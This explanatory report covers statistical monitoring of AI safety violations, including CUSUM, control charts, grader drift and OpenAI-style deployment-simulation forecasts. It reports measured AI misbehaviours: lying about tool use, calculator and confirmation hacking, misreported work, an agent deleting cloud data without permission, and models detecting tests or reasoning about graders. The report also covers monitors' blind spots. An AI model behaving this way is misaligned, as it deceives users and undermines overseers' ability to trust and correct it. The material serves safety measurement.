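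| Category | Flags, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 (approximate) | Actual change | Change that chance could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 130 and 1,448 | 3.2-fold rise | 1.16-fold |
| Hate | 36 and 273 | 2.2-fold rise | 1.34-fold |
| Sexual content | 177 and 771 | 1.24-fold rise | 1.15-fold |
| Harassment | 112 and 444 | 1.13-fold rise | 1.19-fold |
| Self-harm | 10 and 26 | 1.35-fold fall | 1.84-fold |

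The fall in self-harm is proportionally larger than the rise in sexual content, but the evidence for it is much weaker. With so few self-harm flags, the rate would have had to fall by almost half to be distinguishable from noise. Rare categories are often the most serious, and a company will be slowest to notice problems in them.

### Testing 20 categories every week

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in 5% of the comparisons where nothing has changed. A company that tests 20 categories every week should expect 20 × 0.05 = 1 false alarm a week, or about 52 a year. If the categories vary independently, 64% of weeks will have at least one.

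The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 categories, each has to pass at the 0.25% level, and a false alarm in any of them comes only about once in 20 weeks. The changes in hate and lying about tools from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 easily pass this stricter test. The rise in sexual content does not, because chance would produce a rise that large about 0.9% of the time. The correction also makes real changes harder to detect, so it is more suitable for publishing a claim that a model has got worse than for deciding whether to have someone read 50 conversations.

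In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI used a loose statistical standard to compare predicted violation rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship, with those for GPT-5.5. It tested for differences at the 10% level and said that it had not corrected for multiple comparisons. It used Fisher's exact test, which takes the total number of violations as given and calculates how often chance would split them at least this unevenly between the two models. Four changes met the standard: a 40% rise in sexual content, and falls of roughly 40% in poor mental health replies, 30% in misrepresented work and 10% in concealed uncertainty. With about 20 categories, chance could produce up to two such results even if the models behaved identically, so it would be unwise to rely on any one of the four without more data.

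Checking one category repeatedly causes the same problem. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) examined a common way of monitoring an automated judge, which is to rerun a test at the 5% significance level on recent data each time a new observation arrives. On streams where nothing changed, this gave a false alarm 75% of the time. On streams that did change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change. A dashboard that refreshes every hour carries the same risk, because someone who keeps looking will eventually see a "significant" rise even if nothing has changed.

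### What else can move a rate

A significant difference means that the two samples probably came from traffic with different violation rates, but the model may not have caused it. OpenAI sampled GPT-5 from August to November, GPT-5.2 over Christmas and GPT-5.4 during two weeks in March, so the columns of the first table differ in season as well as model. Students use ChatGPT differently in term time, and an election or a war may change how often people ask about a particular group. OpenAI lists product changes, new tools, world events and seasons among the things that alter its traffic.

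Operators also change the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports that its coding agent went beyond what users intended more often when the system prompt stressed persistence. Editing the system prompt can therefore change the violation rate even when the model stays the same.

Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly rates varied during each model's deployment with how much they changed from one model to the next. They left out GPT-5.4, which they had sampled too briefly, and any week with less than half the usual amount of data. The median variation within one model's deployment was larger than the median change between models. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between models were larger, so the biggest shifts tended to come with a new model. They add that changes to system prompts and other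 adjustments after release complicate the comparison.

Some of the weekly variation is probably sampling noise. If the 200,000 GPT-5 conversations were spread evenly over the sampling period, there were about 14,000 each week. At a rate of 11.4 per 100,000, the graders would have flagged hate in only one or two conversations a week. One flag in the first week and three in the next would look like a threefold rise.

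Real weekly variation weakens the evidence that hate violations rose. If the true rate varies by about 30% from week to week for reasons unrelated to the model, GPT-5.4's figure depends on which two weeks OpenAI happened to sample, and grading more conversations from those weeks would not help. Including this variation for both models reduces z from 4.5 to about 2.6. The hate rate probably still rose, but the evidence is much weaker than the flag counts suggest. Sampling 50,000 conversations a week for 14 weeks would have required the same amount of grading as 350,000 a week for two, and would have been better evidence of what GPT-5.4 normally does.

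### When the mix of traffic changes

A company's overall rate can rise even when no part of its service has got worse. Suppose the rate is 20 per 100,000 turns in ordinary chat and 200 in agent work. At first, agent work makes up 5% of turns. The overall rate is

0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 200 = 29

A few months later agent work has become popular and makes up 15% of turns:

0.85 × 20 + 0.15 × 200 = 47

The overall rate has risen by 62%, although the rates for chat and agent work are still 20 and 200. A significance test would correctly show that the rise was not due to chance, and the engineers could spend weeks looking for a fault in the model.

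Standardisation removes this effect. Staff calculate the rate separately for each kind of traffic and then combine the rates using a fixed mix, for example the original 95% and 5%. The table adds a case in which the model improves by 10% in both kinds of work:

| | Chat | Agent work | Agent share | Overall rate | Standardised rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 200 | 5% | 29 | 29 |
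| Later, same model | 20 | 200 | 15% | 47 | 47 × 0.62 ≈ 29 |
| Later, improved model | 18 | 180 | 15% | 42 | 26 |

In the second row, the standardised rate is again 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 200, so it stays at 29. In the last row, the overall rate is nearly 50% higher than at the start, even though the model has become safer at everything it does. The overall rate is still worth publishing because people are encountering more violations per 100,000 turns. The standardised rate shows whether the model behaves worse when people ask for the same things.

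Standardisation accounts only for differences between categories that the company tracks separately. If agent work shifts from tidying folders to managing servers, its violation rate may rise for the same reason as before, and staff would have to divide the category further. Each division leaves fewer violations to count in each category. If 5% of a sample of 100,000 turns is agent work, a rate of 200 violations per 100,000 agent turns amounts to only 10 violations.

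An overall rate can also hide a rise in a single topic. Li simulated a drop in quality in one topic, on a measure where the cheap judge that scored every item could not detect the drop. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild drop, even when a stronger judge checked 30% of the items, but one that tracked each topic separately did detect it at the same cost.

The most direct way to hold the mix of tasks constant is to give two models the same tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced the final turn of 54,218 past coding tasks by OpenAI employees. The monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. If both models were equally likely to misbehave, the 107 flags would split like coin tosses and each model would usually get 43 to 64, so Astra's 34 is unlikely to be due to chance. Astra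 had 53% fewer flags than Sol, but with so few flags the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and this might have made it behave better. In tasks where neither model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The tasks were simulated, so the result compares the two models but doesn't estimate how often either would be flagged in production.

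### When the grader changes

Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking to grade all four models in the production study, so a change of grader does not explain the differences between the columns. Later figures from OpenAI are harder to add to the table, because OpenAI says it changed its simulation pipeline so much that it could not fairly check even its own predictions for GPT-5.5. For the same reason, it is not safe to compare OpenAI's predictions for Sol in the GPT-5.6 card with GPT-5.4's rates. OpenAI predicts 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000 turns, about 86% below GPT-5.4's measured rate, and about 20 poor mental health replies per 100,000, roughly four times GPT-5.4's 5.2.

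Test scores have the same problem. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI scored the model 0.868 on difficult prompts about hate, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. Staff traced the low score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, which don't violate policy. In the GPT-5.6 card, GPT-5.5 scores 1.000 in the same category. By then OpenAI had also merged its hate and harassment tests and may have used a later version of the model, so the correction may not explain the whole difference. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi complains that many measurements in the newer card are incompatible with earlier ones.

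A company that rents its grader from another provider may not know when the grader changes, because the provider can update the model without notice. Li proposes checking for such changes with an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people have already labelled. At regular intervals, the current grader scores one of these items again. Because the items and their human labels never change, any shift in the gap between the grader's scores and the human ones must come from a change in the grader. One alarm monitors the anchors and another monitors the product. If the anchor alarm goes off before the product alarm or soon after it, the software attributes the product alarm to the grader, because a changed grader makes that alarm unreliable.

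Li tested this with two real changes. When the judge was changed from one version of Google's Gemini to another, the software correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, which also disturbed the product scores, the software was right in 110 of 120 runs. In a second test on summaries, where the stricter prompt shifted the scores more, the software was right in all 240 runs.

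These were quality scores for ordinary answers, and rare violations would be harder. If a new grader wrongly flags an extra 10 in every 100,000 harmless replies, a harassment rate of 60 per 100,000 will rise by a sixth. An anchor set with 1,000 harmless replies would contain an average of only 0.1 such mistakes, so it would usually show none. A company that plans to replace its grader can do better by running the old and new versions on the same week of traffic. If the old one flags 60 of 100,000 replies and the new one flags 75, staff know that the new grader accounts for a jump of about a quarter in the published rate, and they can read the replies on which the two disagree.

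### Control charts

Factories use control charts to tell trends from noise. Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart at an AT&T production facility in 1924, according to *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025). Workers take a measurement at regular intervals and plot it on a chart marked with an upper and a lower limit. If the points stay inside the limits and form no obvious pattern, workers treat the process as "in control" and leave it alone. If a point falls outside the limits, they look for a specific cause.

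Engineers usually place the limits three standard deviations from the average. For a count of rare events, the standard deviation is about the square root of the average. Suppose a company grades 100,000 replies a week and averages 2 serious violations of some kind. The upper limit is 2 + 3 × √2, or about 6.2, so a week with 7 or more violations sets off an alarm. If the underlying rate stays the same, a false alarm occurs about once in 220 weeks. The lower limit is below zero, so the chart cannot signal an improvement.

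The chart is slow to detect moderate changes because it uses only one week's count at a time. If the true rate doubles to 4, a week with 7 or more violations occurs only about once in nine weeks. The counts over five weeks might be 4, 3, 6, 2 and 5. None of these reaches 7, but their total of 20 is well above the 10 the company should expect at the old rate.

### Adding up small excesses with CUSUM

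The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total of the excess. Each week, staff update a score S using the number of violations x:

S = max(0, S + x − k)

The allowance k lies between the normal count and the count the monitoring team wants to detect. A week with more than k violations raises S, and a week with fewer lowers it. The max(0, …) keeps S from falling below zero. Without it, a long quiet period could push S so low that it would hide a later rise. An alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold h.

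For counts like these, the best k is the difference between the two averages divided by the natural logarithm of their ratio. To detect a rise from 2 to 4, that is 2/0.693, or about 2.9, which rounds to 3. With h set at 5, nine weeks might look like this, with the true rate doubling at the start of week 5:

| Week | Violations (x) | x − 3 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
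| 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | +3 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| 9 | 5 | +2 | 5, alarm |

CUSUM detects the doubling in its fifth week, while the control chart would still be silent, because no week had 7 violations.

The threshold sets the balance between speed and false alarms. These averages come from treating the weekly counts as independent random events, with S starting at zero:

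| Method | Average weeks to detect a doubling | Average weeks between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, h = 3 | 3.3 | 37 |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 5.2 | 190 |
| CUSUM, h = 7 | 7.1 | 890 |
| Control chart, alarm at 7 violations | 9.0 | 220 |

With a threshold of 5, CUSUM detects the doubling almost four weeks sooner than the chart and gives only slightly more false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 3 detects it another two weeks sooner but makes false alarms five times as frequent. With 20 categories at a threshold of 5, the company would get a false alarm in one of them about every nine or ten weeks, which seems tolerable.

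CUSUM needs an accurate baseline. If the normal count is 2.5 a week but the company believes it is 2, false alarms at a threshold of 5 come every 40 weeks instead of every 190. Estimating a rate of 2 per 100,000 to within 20% takes about 96 violations, or nearly a year of weekly samples, and by then the company has probably released another model. It may do better to grade more replies of the kinds most likely to contain the violation, or to accept that it will notice only large changes in this category.

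Staff also have to keep the sample size the same or adjust the allowance, k. If graders read 150,000 replies one week instead of 100,000, the normal count is 3 and k should be 4.5. CUSUM will react to a changed grader or a new mix of traffic as readily as to a worse model, so staff need to standardise the counts first.

### Uses on language models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as the problem Page worked on, with a threshold chosen to limit false alarms while keeping the detection delay short. It notes that successive interactions may be dependent, which the simple calculations above ignore. A single user who sends 30 abusive requests in an afternoon could set off a CUSUM alarm. The paper also notes that after a detector signals a real change, the earlier calibration may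 no longer hold and staff may have to redo it.

Ordinary CUSUM can react only to changes in something staff have already chosen to count. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that changes what it measures as data arrive. At each step, the software generates a hypothesis about how the text may have changed, such as that replies have become more hostile. It then bets a little imaginary money that the next item will score higher on that feature than the average of a set of older items. If the hypothesis is right, the money grows, and the software raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

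The betting can limit false alarms even though the guesses keep changing. A new bet of one unit starts at every step. If nothing has changed, no strategy can make a profit on average, so after 200 steps the expected total is at most 200 units. With an alarm threshold of 200 units, the average wait for a false alarm is therefore at least 200 steps. The Shiryaev–Roberts method adds up the money from all the bets, while a form of CUSUM uses only the most successful bet.

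This guarantee is exact only if the software has the true average from before the change. Zhou and colleagues estimate it from older items and found that as few as 30 were enough to control false alarms in their experiments. They tested the method on three sets of real text and images, including records from an AI scribe, which writes up doctors' consultations. At the same false-alarm level, the adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones. When the change was simple enough to describe in words, a language model that proposed features to watch was the fastest and could also identify what had changed.

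*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses prediction-powered inference to deal with a shortage of human labels. The researchers gave a small model questions to answer and, from step 200 on, added harder ones that it could not answer correctly. The method significantly cut the average time to an alarm. More accurate graders gave a tighter estimate of how often the answers were wrong.

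*CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies CUSUM within a single answer. A monitor follows a small model as it works through a mathematics problem and intervenes when the reasoning seems to go wrong. The researchers set the threshold so that just under 5% of healthy solutions would trigger the monitor. The resulting threshold was about 11 on one set of problems and 48 on another, so a company that copied a threshold from one product to another could get far too many alarms or almost none.

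*MATRI* (2026) describes a health assistant for pregnant women and new mothers whose reviewers check conversations each week for missed emergencies, needless escalations and technical faults. They do this to find and fix recurring problems, not to estimate a safety rate or measure a trend, and they changed the procedure as they discovered new kinds of failure. If they counted more missed emergencies one month than the month before, the assistant might have got worse, or the reviewers might have learned what to look for.

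## Forecasting a new model's violation rates before release

A new model may break rules more or less often than the old one, so the old model's violation rates are an unreliable baseline. OpenAI's violation rate for hate, for example, more than tripled from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. A team that expected the old rate to continue would have had to work out whether the model, its users or the grader had caused the increase. A forecast made before release gives the team a better figure to compare with the real rate, and can help the company decide whether the model is ready.

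OpenAI forecasts a new model's violation rates by having it write replies in conversations that people had with the old model, a method it calls deployment simulation. The blogger thezvi prefers this focus on real traffic to OpenAI's earlier focus on difficult prompts, arguing that being able to trick a model into a hateful statement matters little if hateful replies are rare in practice. Anthropic has used a related method, resampling transcripts from Claude Code to test for destructive actions.

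### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose a tenant asks GPT-5.2 for help with a letter to a landlord. After two drafts, the tenant's third message asks for a version that will frighten the landlord. Williams and colleagues would use this conversation to forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour in five steps:

1. They draw a random sample of user messages from conversations with GPT-5.2, which happens to include the tenant's third message. They keep the conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
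2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the released product.
3. Software searches all the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. The team adds any important new kind to its list, fixes the wording of each grader's prompt and runs the graders. The share of replies they flag in each category is the forecast.
5. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compares the results with the forecast.

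GPT-5.4 writes only the last reply, after two replies from GPT-5.2 have already shaped the conversation. If GPT-5.4 had written those replies too, it might have calmed the tenant down at the start, and the tenant would not have sent the third message. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The same graders measure the violation rate before and after release, so a forecast can match the rate measured after release and still be far from the true rate. A grader that misses half of all harassing replies, for example, will miss them both times. OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

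### How OpenAI tested the forecasts

The study used about 1.3 million conversations and the 20 categories that OpenAI tracks. The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, it filed its forecasts and planned tests in a public registry so that it could not quietly change either after seeing the results.

The team filed its original forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts, now the main ones, on 20 April, when the model had been in use for about six weeks. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day, so the team made the main forecasts without knowing the outcome.

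Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One uses the previous model's violation rates as the forecast. The other converts the new model's score on the Challenging Prompts test into a predicted rate. The team fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the three earlier models' scores and production rates, then read off the rate for GPT-5.4's score. They did this separately for each of the nine categories the test covers.

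A line fitted to three points can give a very inaccurate forecast. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the challenging prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted only 0.7 violations per 100,000 turns. The actual rate was 11.4, close to the simulation's forecast of 12.0.

### Will a violation become more or less common?

In the nine categories, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7, about as many as expected by chance. Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of such cases.

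Three of the six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts were about extremism. Every model had a perfect score in that category, so the test predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. The simulation still did better, but ten cases are too few to show by how much. Counting the ties as errors is fair, however, because a test that every model passes can't be used to predict a rise in violations.

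In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times. Some of these changes were too small for any method to predict, such as a fall in self-harm from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000.

The simulation made one error on a large change. It predicted that the rate of disallowed sexual content would fall by about a third from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but the rate rose by two-thirds. This error would have been serious because someone relying on the forecast would have worried less about a category that was about to get worse.

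### How close were the predicted rates?

The predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three models. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

The correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Some categories are a hundred times as common as others, and any method that identifies the common ones will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates, and the median error is about 1.5 for both.

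These nine categories include some of the best and worst forecasts, in flags per 100,000 turns:

| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Evaluation awareness | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
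| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly how much the rate of lying about tools would rise, which was more than threefold, so that forecast would have been very useful. But it underestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21, while reusing GPT-5.2's rate would have been wrong by a factor of only about three. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

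#### The comparison with the last model's rates

The team's main hypothesis was that the simulation would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than GPT-5.2's rates did. For each category, they scored a forecast p with

−(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)) / N

where K is the number of flags and N the number of replies examined. The score measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were correct, so lower is better. The simulation had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, which gives no support to the hypothesis.

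The scoring gives common categories much more weight than rare ones, and two categories largely decided the result. If the team had left out fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average. If they had left out lying about tools instead, it would have lost by about two and a half times as much. The average is therefore a poor guide to how well the method forecasts any particular harm, although choosing which categories to leave out after seeing the results would defeat the purpose of registering the test.

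Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where it mattered most, in the categories whose rates changed a lot. It was closer to the real rate than GPT-5.2's rate was in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. However, dividing the categories this way favours the simulation in the first group and the old rates in the second, because the more a rate changes, the worse the old rate is as a forecast. Before release, nobody knows which group a category will fall into.

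#### A result that changed after the team saw the data

The simulation scored better than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories. If neither method were better, each category would be equally likely to favour either one. Of the 512 possible combinations for nine categories, 24 would favour the simulation at least as strongly as the real result did, which gives a p-value of 0.047.

After seeing the production rates, the team found two errors and corrected them before arriving at this figure. One was in the calculation for Challenging Prompts, and the other was the copying mistake in GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts. Both corrections made the simulation look worse.

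| Forecasts | p-value against GPT-5.2's rates | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, before seeing the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| April forecasts, with errors corrected afterwards | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues say that the final comparison with Challenging Prompts should not count as confirmation of their hypothesis, even though its p-value is below the usual 5% threshold. The forecasts made before release also did not clearly beat either alternative. So the study gives good reason to think simulation can detect large changes, but not that the rates it predicts are generally more accurate than last month's figures.

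### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because people use the new model differently. To separate these causes, the team had GPT-5.4 write new replies in production conversations from both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

Suppose the real rate for some category is 40 per 100,000:

| Where GPT-5.4's replies come from | Rate per 100,000 |
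|---|---|
| Real use | 40 |
| Simulation on GPT-5.4's own conversations | 20 |
| Simulation on GPT-5.2's conversations | 30 |

The first two rows use the same model and conversations, so the fall from 40 to 20 must come from the simulated environment. The last two rows differ only in whose conversations the team used, so the rise from 20 to 30 comes from that difference. The final forecast of 30 looks fairly good only because two larger errors partly cancel out.

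In the real data, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was generating replies with different software from the one that serves ChatGPT users, and they have since fixed this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which reports a later set of forecasts, suggests that removing personal details from the old conversations may also cause errors by making graders see fabricated facts where there are none.

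Engineers can improve the simulation, but they cannot know how people will use a model that does not exist yet. Williams and colleagues sampled GPT-5.2's conversations over about seven weeks, and their later analysis suggested that using only the most recent ones might have been better. Even the latest conversations contain few examples of tasks that people won't attempt until a model can do them. They therefore warn that their results do not show how well the method would work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

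#### Comparing one simulation with another

If the environment distorts two models' rates in the same way, comparing their simulated rates removes much of the error. The simulated harassment rate was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, both far below the real rates. Comparing these two figures would have correctly suggested that the harassment rate would change little, whereas comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate with GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 would have suggested a fall of about a third.

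For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI based its predicted changes on this kind of comparison. It also measured the error caused by the environment by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Chance could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance.

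The predicted rates themselves may still depend heavily on the software. In April 2026, OpenAI forecast about 56 harassing replies per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5. In July it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and found no significant difference between the two models in that category. The newer software therefore probably gave GPT-5.5 a rate several times lower than the April forecast. The software change also kept OpenAI from checking the April forecast fairly, so GPT-5.4 is the only one of these models for which OpenAI both made blind ChatGPT forecasts and checked them.

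### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files, websites and other systems that may have changed since the original task. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm being forecast. OpenAI therefore uses another language model to invent plausible results for each tool the agent tries to use.

Williams and colleagues tested this on coding tasks by OpenAI employees, with GPT-5.5 as the agent and GPT-5.4 inventing the tool results. They gave GPT-5.4 four kinds of help:

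- the original run, so that it could repeat what a tool had returned then, including failures;
- a copy of the code from the time of the task, on which it could run commands;
- a searchable collection of tool results from other tasks;
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything.

A separate model, the detector, was then given a real and a simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds. If the endings were indistinguishable, the rate would be 50%. The team had spent eight rounds improving both the simulator and the detector, so the rate may be lower on unfamiliar tasks or with a better detector. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the detector, the rate was about 42% for Sol's runs and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra's.

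One of the coding forecasts also has some support from real use. The simulation predicted that Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that it found increases of similar size when it monitored employees' use of Sol, but it does not publish those figures.

### Can the model tell that it is in a test?

OpenAI says models' awareness of being tested has affected the results of some alignment evaluations. Deployment simulation should reduce this problem because the model sees messages from real people instead of an invented scenario.

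To check this, Williams and colleagues collected GPT-5.2's replies in real conversations, simulated conversations and a range of standard tests. They gave each full conversation to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether the conversation came from real use or a test. They used other monitors to search the reasoning behind the replies for statements about being in an alignment test and for metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

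| | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector calls the conversation a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | Within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate | 1.2–26.8%, in alignment tests |
| Reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | Within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate | 0.84–76.0% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious clues in the tests, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests often involved people trying out the model or asking for help with homework. The standard tests included public exams, coding problems and scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming, but not Challenging Prompts. Those prompts also come from real conversations, so simulation may have no advantage over them in this respect.

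A model may still suspect a test when the conversation is realistic. A commenter on the forum post by Williams and colleagues notes that tool errors and unexpected file changes can raise this suspicion in real use as well as in simulation. If the simulation has fewer such errors than the real product, the model may suspect a test less often than it would with real users.

The results for GPT-5.2 may not hold for newer models or for agents. In the simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. That traffic came from several models, so part of the gap may reflect Astra's tendency to mention tests. The gap is still a reason to repeat the check for every new model.

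### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Independent researchers, who cannot sample ChatGPT's private conversations, can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats. The chats date from 2023 and 2024 and come from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only OpenAI can check forecasts made from this collection against its own violation rates in production.

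Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. Violation rates forecast from these replies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but hardly enough to choose between two similar models.

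Sheahan and Carroll ran a wider comparison, with 19 categories, that also included GPT-5 and an older model, o3. The predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outsider could use such a forecast to tell a very common failure from a very rare one, but not to detect a 50% rise.

Outsiders usually cannot see a model's reasoning either, so both teams repeated their WildChat forecasts for misaligned behaviour without showing it to the grader:

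| Average error for misaligned behaviour | Grader sees the reasoning | Grader does not |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, three models | 2.5× | 3.1× |
| Sheahan and Carroll, five models | 3.6× | 4.0× |

The loss was modest on average, and Williams and colleagues could not rule out that the loss they measured was due to chance. The loss was much larger for concealed uncertainty, with Sheahan and Carroll finding that the error roughly tripled. A confident answer alone gives a grader little evidence that the model was uncertain.

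WildChat was least useful for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. They report errors about 37 times as large as for the other categories. They must have calculated this figure differently from the averages in the table, because these six are among their eight misalignment categories, and the average of 3.6 for those eight would otherwise be impossible. Forecasts for the six were also significantly worse on a separate statistical measure. The reason is that about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

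#### Ranking models from different companies

Because WildChat is public, researchers can also give the same conversations to models from competing companies. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 10,000 prompts and 15 models from four companies. The companies have different rules, so Sheahan and Carroll asked GPT-5.4 to decide whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned, without giving it a list of categories.

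Eleven of the models also appeared in a ranking based on Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to look for serious misalignment. The two rankings put the models in the same order in 53 of 55 pairs. WildChat may therefore reveal something about how models behave when the stakes are high. But Petri's overall scores may depend largely on ordinary failures, such as made-up facts and poorly judged refusals, in which case the agreement is little evidence about rarer and more dangerous behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right.

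They also warn that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the grader changed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and may have the same bias. Repeating the comparison with graders from the other three companies would be a better check.

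## Finding kinds of violation nobody was tracking

OpenAI's 20 graders each check for one kind of violation. If a model starts misbehaving in a way that none of the 20 definitions covers, every grader will output "no" and the measured violation rates won't change. Sampling more conversations doesn't help, because the graders will output "no" for those too. A deployment simulation that uses the same graders won't forecast the new misbehavior either.

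A kind of violation may be missing from the list for one of three reasons:

- The model does something new. Calculator hacking, for example, appeared in ChatGPT with GPT-5.1. The evidence is in the model's replies, its reasoning and its use of tools.
- People use the model in a new way. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer, and its staff could not foresee everything people would try. The evidence is in the requests, sometimes spread over many accounts.
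- The company starts to take an old problem seriously. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had discussed the risk of GPT-4o flattering its users for a while before an update in April 2025 made it obvious. The evidence was there all along, but nobody was counting.

### Asking a model what is wrong

In an open-ended audit, a language model reads a random sample of conversations and describes anything that seems wrong, without a list of categories. This can work because a capable model can recognise some harms without labelled examples, as Claude did with fraud in Anthropic's test of self-assessment. Software then groups similar descriptions, since "made up a quotation" and "invented a source" may refer to the same behaviour. Finally, an adjudicator decides whether each group fits an existing category, needs a new one or is not a problem.

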